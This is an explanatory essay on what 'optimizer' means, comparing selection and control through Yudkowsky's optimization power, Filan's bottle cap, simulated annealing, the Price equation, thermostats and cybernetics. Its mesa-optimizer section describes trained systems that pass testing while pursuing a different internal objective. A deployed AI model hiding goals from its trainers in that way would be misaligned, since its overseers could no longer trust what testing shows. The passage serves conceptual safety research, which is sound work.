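# Selection and control as two meanings of optimization, and whether humans are optimizers

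## What people mean by calling something an optimizer

In mathematics and computer science, an optimizer is a procedure that searches for the best of many options, such as a program that finds the shortest route through a list of towns. Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) use the word more broadly. They have applied it to natural selection, chess programs, the algorithms that train neural networks and human beings, and they disagree about which of these count as optimizers. This matters to them because an optimizer in new circumstances may find new ways to reach its goal, including some that nobody wanted.

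### Small targets in large spaces

Part of this usage comes from several short essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, published in 2008. One of them, *Optimization*, begins with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms are vehicles, and most of those that are vehicles are worse than the Corolla. Even putting the parts of its air conditioner back together at random would almost certainly leave the car without air conditioning. The designers therefore hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possibilities. A chess player looking for a winning move among the legal ones faces the same kind of problem.

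Yudkowsky calls anything that hits targets of this sort an optimization process. Its power depends on how small the target is relative to the space, which *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) expresses in bits. The target is defined only relative to a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. A Corolla is a rare achievement when outcomes are ranked by someone who wants to travel, even though the same space contains faster and safer cars.

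Yudkowsky counted both natural selection and human intelligence as optimization processes. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the book version of another of the 2008 essays, he added that the label is an approximation, because neither evolution nor a human being has a consistent utility function (a single fixed scoring of outcomes). The label describes the kind of work something does, but not how well it does it.

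This account does not describe what happens inside the process, and neither does Yudkowsky's rule of thumb for applying the word. He thought it useful to call a process "optimizing" when an observer can predict it more easily from its goals than from its exact internal state. Someone who plays chess against the computer Deep Blue can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves. By contrast, nobody can normally predict where billiard balls will come to rest without following the collisions. The rule is a sensible guide for an observer with limited knowledge, but whether a process counts as optimizing then depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepted this, and noted that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention goals.

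### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, wanted a criterion that does not shift in this way. He worried that a programmer might train a controller to do some task without realising that the controller itself runs an optimization, aimed at a goal close to the intended one but not identical to it. To catch the problem before switching the controller on, the programmer would have to recognise optimization from the code alone.

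In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Filan examined a family of definitions in which he included Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap meets these definitions because it keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill. But the cap is only a rigid piece of material and optimizes nothing. The optimizing happened earlier, when a designer who wanted to keep water in bottles chose its shape. Filan credited the example to Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher.

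Filan did not consider the cap a decisive counterexample, because Yudkowsky can reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than a description in terms of goals. He therefore added the example of his own liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. If his liver stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and his bank balance would be far lower. The test therefore implies that his liver is optimizing his bank balance, which is absurd. This is the better argument because the appeal to a simpler description no longer helps.

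One reader of the post suggested that the test detects things downstream of an optimizer, as caps and livers both are. Filan answered that the amended test would still place his liver downstream of something that was optimizing his income. Another reader pointed out that a cap actually aiming to keep the bottle shut would succeed in far more circumstances, including when people were trying to open it. This is a real difference between a cap and an optimizer, but it is still a difference in behaviour.

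The test also fails in the opposite direction, as Filan pointed out in a later note, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. In Frankfurt-style thought experiments, which come from moral philosophy, a person chooses to do something while a hidden standby is ready to bring about the same act if the person hesitates. If a system really is working towards a goal but has a standby of this kind behind it, the goal would come about even without the system, so by the test the system is not optimizing.

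### Search, options and an objective

A year after the bottle cap example, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined an optimizer by what happens inside the system. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of options for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This internal-search definition has three conditions, and a system can fail any one of them.

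In this sense, a system is an optimizer only if it carries out a search itself. A short list of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but a program that merely follows those rules is not an optimizer, because it doesn't compare possible moves. A program that looks ahead through possible moves and picks the most promising one is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues don't count ordinary image classifiers as optimizers, because although training has made their errors rare, the finished network does not in general run a search of its own when it labels a picture.

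An optimizer must also have a search space, the set of options that its search could produce and score. The authors allow many kinds of options. For example, a planning program searches through plans, and the learning algorithm that trains a neural network searches through settings of the network's weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds to an input.

Finally, the system must contain an objective function, a rule that gives each option a score. The function must be inside the system because an observer can attribute an objective to any object. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a brick perfectly maximizes the function that equals 1 if the brick does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. They call an objective inferred from behavior a *behavioral objective*, and it is uninformative for bricks and bottle caps.

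A system can contain an objective that isn't labeled as one. When Filan interviewed Evan Hubinger on his podcast, AXRP (2021), he imagined an incompetent programmer who writes a maze-solving program, stores "longest path" under the name "my_utility", and then by mistake writes a "maximizer" that minimizes. The program finds the shortest path. Hubinger replied that its objective is the reverse of what the programmer wrote down, which is right if an objective is whatever score governs the choice. It is harder to say what would count as "explicitly represented" in a brain or a trained network, which has no variable names and no separate line of code for the score. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. In a later review of his own post, Filan knew of no definition that refers to a system's mechanism and avoids his counterexamples.

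### Why structure and not behaviour

"Risks from Learned Optimization", the source of the 2019 definition, argues that whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically runs, and that its inputs and outputs do not settle the question. It repeats the bottle cap example in support. Hubinger gave a further reason on AXRP: systems that work differently inside can behave identically for as long as anyone is testing them. Suppose a developer trains a program on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. Training could produce a program that heads for exits or one that heads for green arrows, and nobody could tell which from its behavior in those mazes. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the two programs would go to different places. Similarly, a system that searches and one that relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that happen to work in familiar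 cases, can behave identically in testing and differently elsewhere.

Hubinger also wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer. That depends partly on how simple the required mechanism is, and a behavioural definition doesn't specify one. Filan objected that training mostly rewards behaviour, so behaviour should be easier to forecast. Hubinger agreed that training mostly rewards behaviour, but replied that when several mechanisms produce the same rewarded behaviour, the rewards cannot determine which of them emerges.

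The reply seems sound, but it means that no one can apply the definition just by watching a system. Hubinger's own example was OpenAI Five, a set of programs that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. They certainly looked as though they were trying to win, but Hubinger could only guess at how they worked inside. He guessed that they ran mostly on heuristics and had no very coherent internal objective.

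### Evolution and the human brain

Hubinger and colleagues wrote the 2019 definition to describe a situation with two optimizers. They call a process that searches through algorithms a *base optimizer*; usually this is the learning algorithm that trains a network. If the algorithm it finds is itself an optimizer, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*, using "mesa" to mean "below", as the opposite of "meta". Each optimizer has its own objective. The base optimizer keeps whatever scores well on the base objective during training, and a mesa-optimizer with a somewhat different objective may score very well on it.

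In their example, evolution is, to a first approximation, selecting organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes. Most organisms, including plants, carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Human brains also do their own goal-directed optimization, which lets people do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. The goals in human brains differ from genetic fitness. Few people care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide to have no children. In this account, evolution is a base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers with their own objectives.

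The authors also offer a simple model of why a base optimizer might produce a searcher at all. Let the base optimizer have *P* bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit halves the set of options still in play, and let its product face *N* different situations, each of which calls for different conduct. An internal search that contributes *x* bits in whatever situation arises costs the base optimizer *f(x)* bits to build. The remainder goes into ready-made rules, and the base optimizer must spread it over all *N* situations. Each situation then receives

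(*P* − *f(x)*)/*N* + *x*

bits in total. One more bit of internal search is worth having as long as it costs fewer than *N* bits to build, so a more varied world favours searchers more strongly. That would explain why plants make do with simple policies while animals with nervous systems can afford complex ones. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, among them that no rule useful in one situation is of any use in another.

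They are just as guarded about the comparison as a whole. They write in a footnote that the true situation with evolution is more complicated, that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny", and that they mean it to be evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof. Taken that way, it shows that a selection process can produce a searcher with different goals, but not how often this happens or whether it happens in machine learning. Hubinger repeated the warning on AXRP, saying that people who dwell on the example can easily forget that humans are not machine learning models.

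The example has nevertheless become standard. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains mesa-optimizers in much the same terms and calls humans "a famous example".

Search may not be the only kind of optimization. The 2019 definition excludes anything, such as a plant, that steers its surroundings effectively without comparing options internally. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that the word "optimizer" covers both selection, in which a process tries out options and keeps a good one, and control, in which a process steers towards a target along the one path it takes.

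Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, but it is also unclear whether they meet the definition. Filan pressed Hubinger on this, noting that he himself jumps at loud noises, conducts an interview because it is in his calendar, and cooks because he is hungry. Hubinger answered that a massive search before every movement would be computationally infeasible, but that people clearly do search and plan some of the time, which makes them mesa-optimizers, if "relatively non-central" ones. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI safety, had already argued the opposite in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* He wrote that because most human optimization is implicit, humans are clearly not mesa-optimizers under the 2019 wording, even though they are supposed to be the prototype. Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, loosened the wording so that people would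 qualify. He defined an optimizer as something that at least sometimes uses foresight and planning to pursue goals, even if those goals are inconsistent.

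## Selection: trying options and keeping the best

Demski separated selection from control, and selection is closer to what a mathematician means by optimization. An optimizer in this sense generates options, scores them and outputs one that scores well. *Selection vs Control* lists four features of the typical case. The process can produce any option in its search space, though it may not have time to produce them all. It gets direct feedback on each option it produces. An option's quality does not depend on which options came before it. Only the final output matters, so a bad option wastes only the time spent on it.

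*Control vs Selection*, a later post on the same distinction, illustrates selection with a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back. Someone looking for a target could inspect as many places as they liked before choosing an answer.

Demski described selection and control as two clusters of cases and did not define them formally, so a process can count as selection even if it lacks one of the typical features.

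### Simulated annealing

Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, a method that Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, borrowed from the physics of cooling materials. They tried it on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the cheapest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. Their problems had up to several thousand cities. The options are routes, and the objective function is the cost of a route, where lower is better.

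An older method, iterative improvement, starts with some route, makes small rearrangements and keeps any that lower the cost. It usually gets stuck at a route that no small change can improve, even though a very different route would be cheaper. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared this to cooling a molten substance so fast that it sets as a glass or as a crystal full of defects. Slow cooling lets the atoms settle into a better arrangement. Simulated annealing imitates slow cooling as follows:

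1. Start with any route, and set a number *T*, the "temperature", to a high value.
2. Make a small random change to the route and compute the change in cost, Δ*E*.
3. If the cost has not risen, keep the new route. If it has risen, keep the new route with probability exp(−Δ*E*/*T*), and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cost settles around a steady level, then lower *T* a little and carry on.
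5. Stop when *T* is so low that no further changes occur, and output the route that remains.

Suppose a change would make the route 10 km longer. The program keeps the change about 90% of the time when *T* is 100 km, about 37% of the time when *T* is 10 km, and less than 1% of the time when *T* is 2 km. Early on, when *T* is high, the program accepts almost any change and can leave a poor region of the search space. Later it accepts little except improvements, so the broad layout of the route takes shape at high temperatures and the details at low ones.

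Annealing has all four marks. Enough small changes will turn any route into any other, and the computer calculates each route's score directly. A route gets the same score whenever the program tries it, and no one has to travel the rejected routes. At any moment the program considers only routes close to the current one, but Demski regarded this as a way of making the search efficient, since every other route remains available.

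A selection process need not find the best option. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992), a review of the method, described a theorem about how slowly the temperature must fall. If the temperature at step *t* is *d*/log *t*, the chance of ending at a best option approaches certainty, provided that *d* is at least as large as the biggest increase in the quantity being minimized that the search may have to accept on its way there. But this takes so long that the theory could not show annealing to be better than checking every option. In practice, annealing beat repeated iterative improvement on the travelling salesman problem but consistently lost to a specialised algorithm. The review also advised keeping a record of the best option found so far, because the last one may be worse.

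### From a single filter to evolution

The simplest selection process is a filter, which goes through a set once and lets some members pass. Selection bias in statistics works like this, as when a telephone poll reaches only the people who answer the phone. A filter is weak because its output can't be better than the best member of the set.

Repeating selection can make it far stronger, provided each round starts with the last round's survivors and adds new variants. For example, a panel of 20 on-off switches might earn one point for each switch that is on. Someone who resets all 20 at random on each try will need about a million tries on average to get them all on. Someone who flips each switch in turn, and keeps each flip that raises the score, needs at most 20. The second method works because partly correct settings earn points. If only the complete setting earned a point, the person couldn't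 tell which flips to keep.

Natural selection works by repetition too. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the next round of variation starts from those offspring. For this reason, Demski called natural selection a much more powerful optimizer than a filter. Useful changes accumulate over generations without any foresight.

Evolution fits the four marks less well than annealing does. Survival is a noisy score, since lightning can kill a well-adapted animal. An inherited trait may also be useful only until predators or competitors evolve a response to it, so the value of an option depends on what came before. And evolution has no final output that earlier generations merely prepare for. Every generation has to survive, so a lineage that becomes unviable for a while dies out, however good its distant descendants might have been.

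Demski saw the last of these difficulties. He considered defining selection as "offline" optimization, in which only the end result counts, and control as "online" optimization, in which performance matters throughout. He rejected this as a complete definition because evolution is obviously selection but looks more like an online process. If he is right about evolution, the fourth mark is typical of selection but not required for it.

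### Price's general account

The population geneticist George Price had asked decades earlier what all kinds of selection have in common. He wrote his answer, *The Nature of Selection*, in about 1971, but it did not appear until twenty years after his death (Price, 1995). It begins with two meanings of the word "selection". In the older meaning, someone picks a subset out of a set, such as 7 good apples out of 12. In Darwin's meaning, nobody does the picking, and offspring are new individuals rather than a subset of their parents.

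Price brought the two together by comparing amounts before and after. Each item *i* has a property *xᵢ*, such as the quality of an apple, an initial amount *wᵢ*, and a corresponding later amount *wᵢ′*. An apple left in the box has a later amount of zero. Selection in relation to *x* has occurred if the later amounts, or the ratios *wᵢ′*/*wᵢ*, are non-randomly related to *x*.

For Darwinian selection, Price counted copies of genes. In his example, six fowl conceive nine chicks, and seven hatch. A gene he calls G makes up 58% of the copies at its position among the parents, 50% among the chicks conceived and 43% among those that hatch. Selection acts against G twice, first through the number of chicks each parent conceives and then through the deaths of embryos.

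The same approach leads to a short equation. Write *sᵢ* for the ratio *wᵢ′*/*wᵢ*. If the items start in equal amounts and selection does not alter their properties, then

change in the average of *x* = Cov(*s*, *x*) / (average of *s*),

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far *s* and *x* vary together. Take four apples of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, and keep the best two. Average quality rises from 2.5 to 3.5. The covariance is 0.5 and the average of *s* is also 0.5, so the equation gives the same increase of 1. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, called the Price equation the basis of the modern theories of kin and group selection, which concern how traits that affect relatives or whole groups can spread.

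Price wanted a "physical" definition of selection, not a "psychological" one, so he left out preferences and decisions. His definition therefore covers a chemical solution in which impure crystals dissolve while pure ones grow, but it excludes picking at random. He remarked that nobody who bought "Selected Eggs" would be content to learn that the seller had picked them at random.

Price's account only partly overlaps with Demski's four marks. Both require several actual options and an outcome that depends on what those options are like. But in Price's model the options can be just the items at hand, and the process need not be able to produce every member of a larger space. The model also needs no score, only a non-random relation between properties and amounts. Within a single step the properties are fixed in advance, which resembles Demski's third mark, but Price put no such condition on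 a series of steps. He also did not require a final output. Evolution therefore fits his definition easily.

Because this definition is so broad, it can establish that selection has occurred but not what the process was selecting for. Price imagined a prospector who picks out mineral samples by their visible gold. If silver tends to occur in the same samples, the prospector's choices also raise the average silver content, so by the definition this is selection in relation to silver too. Applying the internal-search definition requires knowing what the process was selecting for, because that definition requires an objective function inside the system.

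Price also helps explain why a single filter is so limited. Selection depends on variation and uses it up, so a long series of selections needs a source of new variants, such as mutation in evolution or random rearrangements in simulated annealing. Price noted that when selection is weak, this new variation breaks down the order that earlier selection produced. Similarly, if the temperature in simulated annealing stays high, random changes undo good routes as readily as bad ones.

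### Counting the bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power offers a way to compare such processes. The formula in *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the number of bits as

−log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached / all possible outcomes).

If only 1 option in 1,024 is at least as good as the result, the result is worth 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the 10th power. The second best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight, or 1 in 4, are at least as good.

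Typically, about one option in *n* is as good as the best of *n* random tries, so that result is worth about log₂ *n* bits. A thousand tries give about 10 bits and a million give about 20. Each further bit requires twice as many tries, so blind sampling soon runs out of time, however fast it is.

The measure suits selection because a selection process supplies everything the formula needs. The search space defines the possible outcomes, the objective function ranks them, and a randomly chosen option provides a natural comparison. Demski called the situation "fairly objective" for this reason. For example, there are 181,440 different round trips through ten cities. If just one is cheapest, a program that finds it has achieved about 17.5 bits.

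One objection to the measure, raised by the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), is that it records how hard a solution would be to find by chance, but not how good the solution is. An AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reader replied that such a problem leaves little room for improvement, and that the measure rightly shows how thoroughly the AI has searched. That is a fair defence of the number as a measure of search, but it still doesn't tell us how much the search matters.

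Looking only at the ranking of outcomes can even favour the worse of two actions. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) gives an example with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4. One action always brings about the middle outcome. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores about 0.58 bits. Another action leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability. It scores about 0.79 bits on average, but its expected value is only 2, compared with 3 for the first action.

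To repair the measure, the same post lists properties that a better one should have. For instance, it should not change when the values are rescaled, it should rise whenever the expected value rises, and the score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its outcomes. The post proves that any measure with all six of its formal properties is just the expected value on a rescaled version of the original scale, so a separate measure of optimization would add little. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the averaging requirement. His version measures the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have produced a result at least as good.

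Other critics objected that the number leaves out effort. Turning on all 20 switches in the earlier example scores 20 bits, whether it takes a million random settings or 20 well-judged flips. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a reader complained that exhaustive search, which tries everything, would get full marks. Armstrong answered that time limits already affect the score, because an AI that faces destruction in a year and is still searching when the year ends has achieved nothing. This is correct, but the score then measures the whole system, including its hardware and available time, so a clever method and a large computer can get the same score. The research group Dovetail, in a glossary entry also titled *Optimization*, reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, as power in physics is energy per unit of time.

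The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a possible output. Armstrong considered a program that has to print a whole number and does better the smaller the number is. If it prints 0, it gets about 33 bits with a ten-digit printer and about 66 with a twenty-digit printer, although the task is no harder. The same problem arises for a program that finds the cheapest trip through ten cities. Counting every list of ten city names as a possible output, including lists that repeat a city, gives that program about 29 bits instead of 17.5.

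When outcomes are not equally likely, the formula needs a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without optimization. Power is then −log₂ of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. Yudkowsky knew that people's impressions of a solution depend on such a baseline. They start from what they find easy, so a solution that is obvious to a human seems unimpressive even if a chimpanzee could hardly have found it. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) argued that choosing the baseline is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and anyone who knew the right baseline probabilities for both places would already know most of what the measure was supposed to show.

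For a selection process these choices are at least explicit, because a programmer has to specify the options and the scores before the search can run. Two people who agree on that specification, and on sampling its options evenly, will calculate the same number of bits. A thermostat or a guided missile takes a single path and has no list of alternatives, so an observer has to supply them.

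## Control: steering a variable towards a target

A controller senses a variable, acts on it, senses the result and acts again. It can't go back to the start and try something else. When people call a controller an optimizer, they mean that it steers a variable towards a target as events unfold, whether or not it compares options.

A simple controller has a sensor that measures the variable, an actuator that changes it, and a target value. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) also describes a comparator, which outputs the difference between the measurement and the target as an error signal. If the actuator pushes the variable in the direction that shrinks the error, the loop has negative feedback. Living bodies keep their blood pressure and temperature steady this way. The target in such cases is a range rather than an exact value, and is built into the controller's structure,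 so nothing has to choose it.

### A room with a thermostat

Take a room at temperature *T* that leaks heat to the outdoors, where the temperature is *T*ₒᵤₜ. A thermostat with target *T*∗ runs a heater in proportion to the error. The room then warms or cools at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = −*a*(*T* − *T*ₒᵤₜ) + *c*(*T*∗ − *T*).

The first term is the leak and the second is the heater. Let *a* be 0.1 per hour and *c* be 0.9 per hour, with a target of 20 degrees and an outdoor temperature of 0. The room stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens at

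*T* = (*a* *T*ₒᵤₜ + *c* *T*∗)/(*a* + *c*) = (0 + 18)/1 = 18 degrees.

At that point the heater adds 1.8 degrees an hour and the room loses 1.8 degrees an hour.

If the outdoor temperature then falls by 10 degrees, the room begins to cool, the error grows, and the heater's output rises until the room settles at 17 degrees. If the output had stayed the same, the room would have fallen by the full 10 degrees, to 8. The thermostat limits the drop to 1 degree without an outdoor thermometer, an effect engineers call disturbance rejection. The share of an outdoor change that reaches the room is *a*/(*a* + *c*), which here is one tenth.

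Even in steady weather, the room stays 2 degrees below its target. This gap, called the residual error, remains because the heater's output is proportional to the error, so at exactly 20 degrees the heater would switch off and the room would cool. A stronger response narrows the gap. With *c* at 9.9, the room settles at 19.8 degrees. A controller that also adds up past errors keeps raising the heat until the gap is gone, as long as the weather is steady. But neither change lets the thermostat respond to a cold snap before the room has started to cool.

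Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered control by error basically weak because it must always leave some variation, whereas a regulator that senses the cause of a disturbance can in principle be perfect. Their example is a cow. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but this reflex is only a reserve and can't act until the blood has cooled. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without any initial fall, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

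A heater could do the same by reading the outdoor temperature and supplying *a*(*T*∗ − *T*ₒᵤₜ), which is what a room at 20 degrees loses. That would hold the room at 20 in any weather, provided the heater has the right value of *a*. If someone leaves a window open and the leak doubles to 0.2 when it is 0 degrees outdoors, the heater still supplies 2 degrees an hour and the room cools to 10. With the feedback thermostat, the room cools only from 18 to about 16.4. Conant and Ashby called control by error "demonstrably inferior", but that ranking assumes the regulator has accurate information about the causes and their effects. When that information is poor, feedback can do better.

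### The missile's other paths

Demski's main example of control in *Selection vs Control* is a heat-seeking missile. Its sensors detect heat and its actuators change its course, but it flies only one path, even if it can predict its target's position. When simulated annealing tries a bad route, it loses only a little computing time, but a bad turn can make the missile miss its target, because every turn changes which later turns are still possible. The missile gets partial feedback along the way, but the full outcome is available only when it is too late to act on it.

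A guided missile's success is hard to measure because a hit is impressive only if most alternative flights would have missed, and those flights never took place. If 1 in 1,000 flights would hit the target with the fins moving at random, and 1 in 4 with the fins locked in line with the launch crew's aim, then by Yudkowsky's measure the same hit is worth about 10 bits against the first baseline and 2 bits against the second. The higher figure includes credit to the guidance system for not spoiling the crew's aim. "At random" is also ambiguous, because the odds of a hit depend on how often the fins move. Random twitches every millisecond largely cancel out, while swinging to a new position every few seconds carries the missile far off course.

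The thermostat has the same problem. When it is −10 degrees outdoors, the room is at 17. That is 27 degrees warmer than it would be with no heater, and 9 degrees warmer than with the heater stuck at its earlier output. We can calculate both differences from physics, but physics doesn't determine which one measures how much the thermostat achieved. We can choose between two missiles without solving this problem, by firing both at similar targets and counting the hits, but we would have to solve it to say how much optimization either missile performs.

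An observer also has to work out what the target is. Demski pointed out that a controller need not represent its objective explicitly, so the observer may have to infer it. Someone who watched the room and never saw the thermostat's dial might well conclude that the target was 18 degrees. Measuring the heater would not settle the matter, because

0.9(20 − *T*) = 1.8 + 0.9(18 − *T*).

The left side describes a heater that aims at 20 degrees and falls short. The right side describes one that aims at 18 and also gives off a constant background heat. Both describe the same heater and predict the same behaviour in any weather. The label on a shop-bought thermostat's dial shows which target is meant, but a controller that evolved has no label. Demski concluded that an observer can measure control relative to any chosen target, and that no target is the "correct" one. He thought someone might still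 devise a measure of "control power" that rates bottle caps very low and thermostats high, but he did not propose a formula.

### Purpose as feedback

The attempt to explain goals by feedback is much older than this debate. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

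Many scientists distrusted teleology, or explanation by purposes, because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Feedback removes that difficulty. A target-seeking torpedo steers by its present error, the gap between its current state and the goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues called an object's behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They thought only some machines were purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave randomly, and a clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can just as well fire it at random, whereas the torpedo is purposeful in itself.

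They then wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". Yet they classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it. The two statements are compatible only because they required signals from the goal "at some time", and the snake sees the frog before it strikes.

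Their account of how feedback fails is more successful. A machine that follows a moving light may turn too far. It then receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. They noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass to drink, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback. The thermostat in the equation never overshoots, because its heater responds instantly. A delay between heater and sensor could make it overshoot, and raising *c* to reduce the residual error would make the overshoot worse.

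The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the whole approach in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He restated negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose that behaviour. On this description, the loop consists of ordinary causes and effects, and talk of purpose seems to add nothing. He also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

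His counterexample was a compass needle, which swings back to north whenever someone pushes it aside. According to Ernst von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that the needle's behaviour is passive, but conceded that it seems desirable to regard its motion as purposeful, with the resting position as its goal. This concession contradicts the 1943 classification, in which only active behaviour, where the object itself supplies the energy, can be purposeful.

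The thermostat equation shows how general the problem is. The leak term, −*a*(*T* − *T*ₒᵤₜ), has the same form as the heater term, *c*(*T*∗ − *T*). A room with no heater therefore drifts back to the outdoor temperature after any disturbance, as if that temperature were its target.

Von Glasersfeld answered that the magnetic field alone determines where the needle comes to rest, whereas a feedback device responds to the relation between an incoming signal and a reference value inside the device. This separates the two cases. Turning the thermostat's dial changes how much heat the same room temperature produces, and the unheated room has no such dial. But the answer depends on what is inside the device, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had deliberately limited themselves to inputs and outputs. Their definition has the same weakness as the behavioural tests that count a bottle cap as an optimizer.

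### Controlling what the sensor reports

William Powers, an American who applied control theory to psychology, held that behaviour is the control of perceptual input, meaning that an organism acts to keep what it senses close to an internal reference. The foreword to *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) contrasts this view with conventional psychology, which treats behaviour as movement that a stimulus evokes.

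A thermostat controls its sensor's reading, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as the reading tracks it. If a lamp beside the sensor makes it read 3 degrees too high, and the temperature outdoors is 0, the room settles at 15.3 degrees and the sensor reads 18.3. The lamp has lowered the room's temperature by 2.7 degrees but raised the reading by only 0.3.

*How Purposeful Adaptive Responses to Adverse Conditions Facilitate Successful Auditory Functioning* gives a human example. A person struggling to follow a conversation moves towards the speaker until the words are clear enough. The person is guided by their own comprehension and isn't aiming for a particular distance from the speaker.

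This account also explains why one goal can produce many different actions. *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control* argues that the discrepancy between goal and perception, rather than the goal alone, directs action. For example, we can predict that a driver in gusty wind will keep the car in its lane, but not how they will move the steering wheel to do so.

An observer can therefore partly infer a target by disturbing several variables and seeing which ones hardly move. In the lamp example, this test correctly picks out the sensor's reading and not the room. It identifies the controlled variable but not the exact target value, since a residual error can still mislead the observer.

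Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* extends the view to whole organisms and describes them as collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. Experiments are needed to establish how well this describes people, because the logic of feedback alone can't.

### How many responses a controller needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a leading figure in cybernetics, asked what any successful regulator must have, whatever it is made of. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) explains that he recast a system's purpose as keeping certain essential variables, such as an animal's blood temperature, within limits. A regulator then succeeds if outcomes vary little even though disturbances vary a lot.

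His law of requisite variety puts a limit on this. Suppose that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

In a simple model, a room's final temperature is the outdoor temperature, which can be 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 degrees, plus whatever the heater adds. A heater with two settings adds either nothing or 12 degrees. If it is on for the three coldest cases and off for the others, the room ends up at 12, 16 or 20 degrees. With six disturbances and only two responses, no switching rule can produce fewer than three outcomes. A heater with six suitable settings could bring the room to 20 degrees every time.

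The law states a necessary but not sufficient condition, so a heater with all six settings still fails if it switches to the wrong ones. The limit also does not apply in this form when different disturbances have the same effect, as when thick walls keep the room equally warm on cool and cold days.

### Whether a good regulator must be a model

Conant and Ashby asked what a regulator needs besides enough responses. The claim in their title, that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, became a slogan of cybernetics. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents it as a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, requiring a regulator to have a representation of the system as well as enough variety in its responses.

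The theorem itself concerns three things: an event *S* in the system, a response *R* by the regulator, and an outcome *Z* that *S* and *R* jointly determine. Regulation is best when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators gives one definite response to each event in the system, so *R* is a function of *S*.

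Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, illustrates the proof with three equally likely system states. In two of them, the regulator always brings about outcome 1. In the third, it tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to outcome 1 and one that leads to outcome 3. Outcome 1 then has probability 5/6 and outcome 3 has probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead brings about outcome 1 in all three states, the entropy falls to zero.

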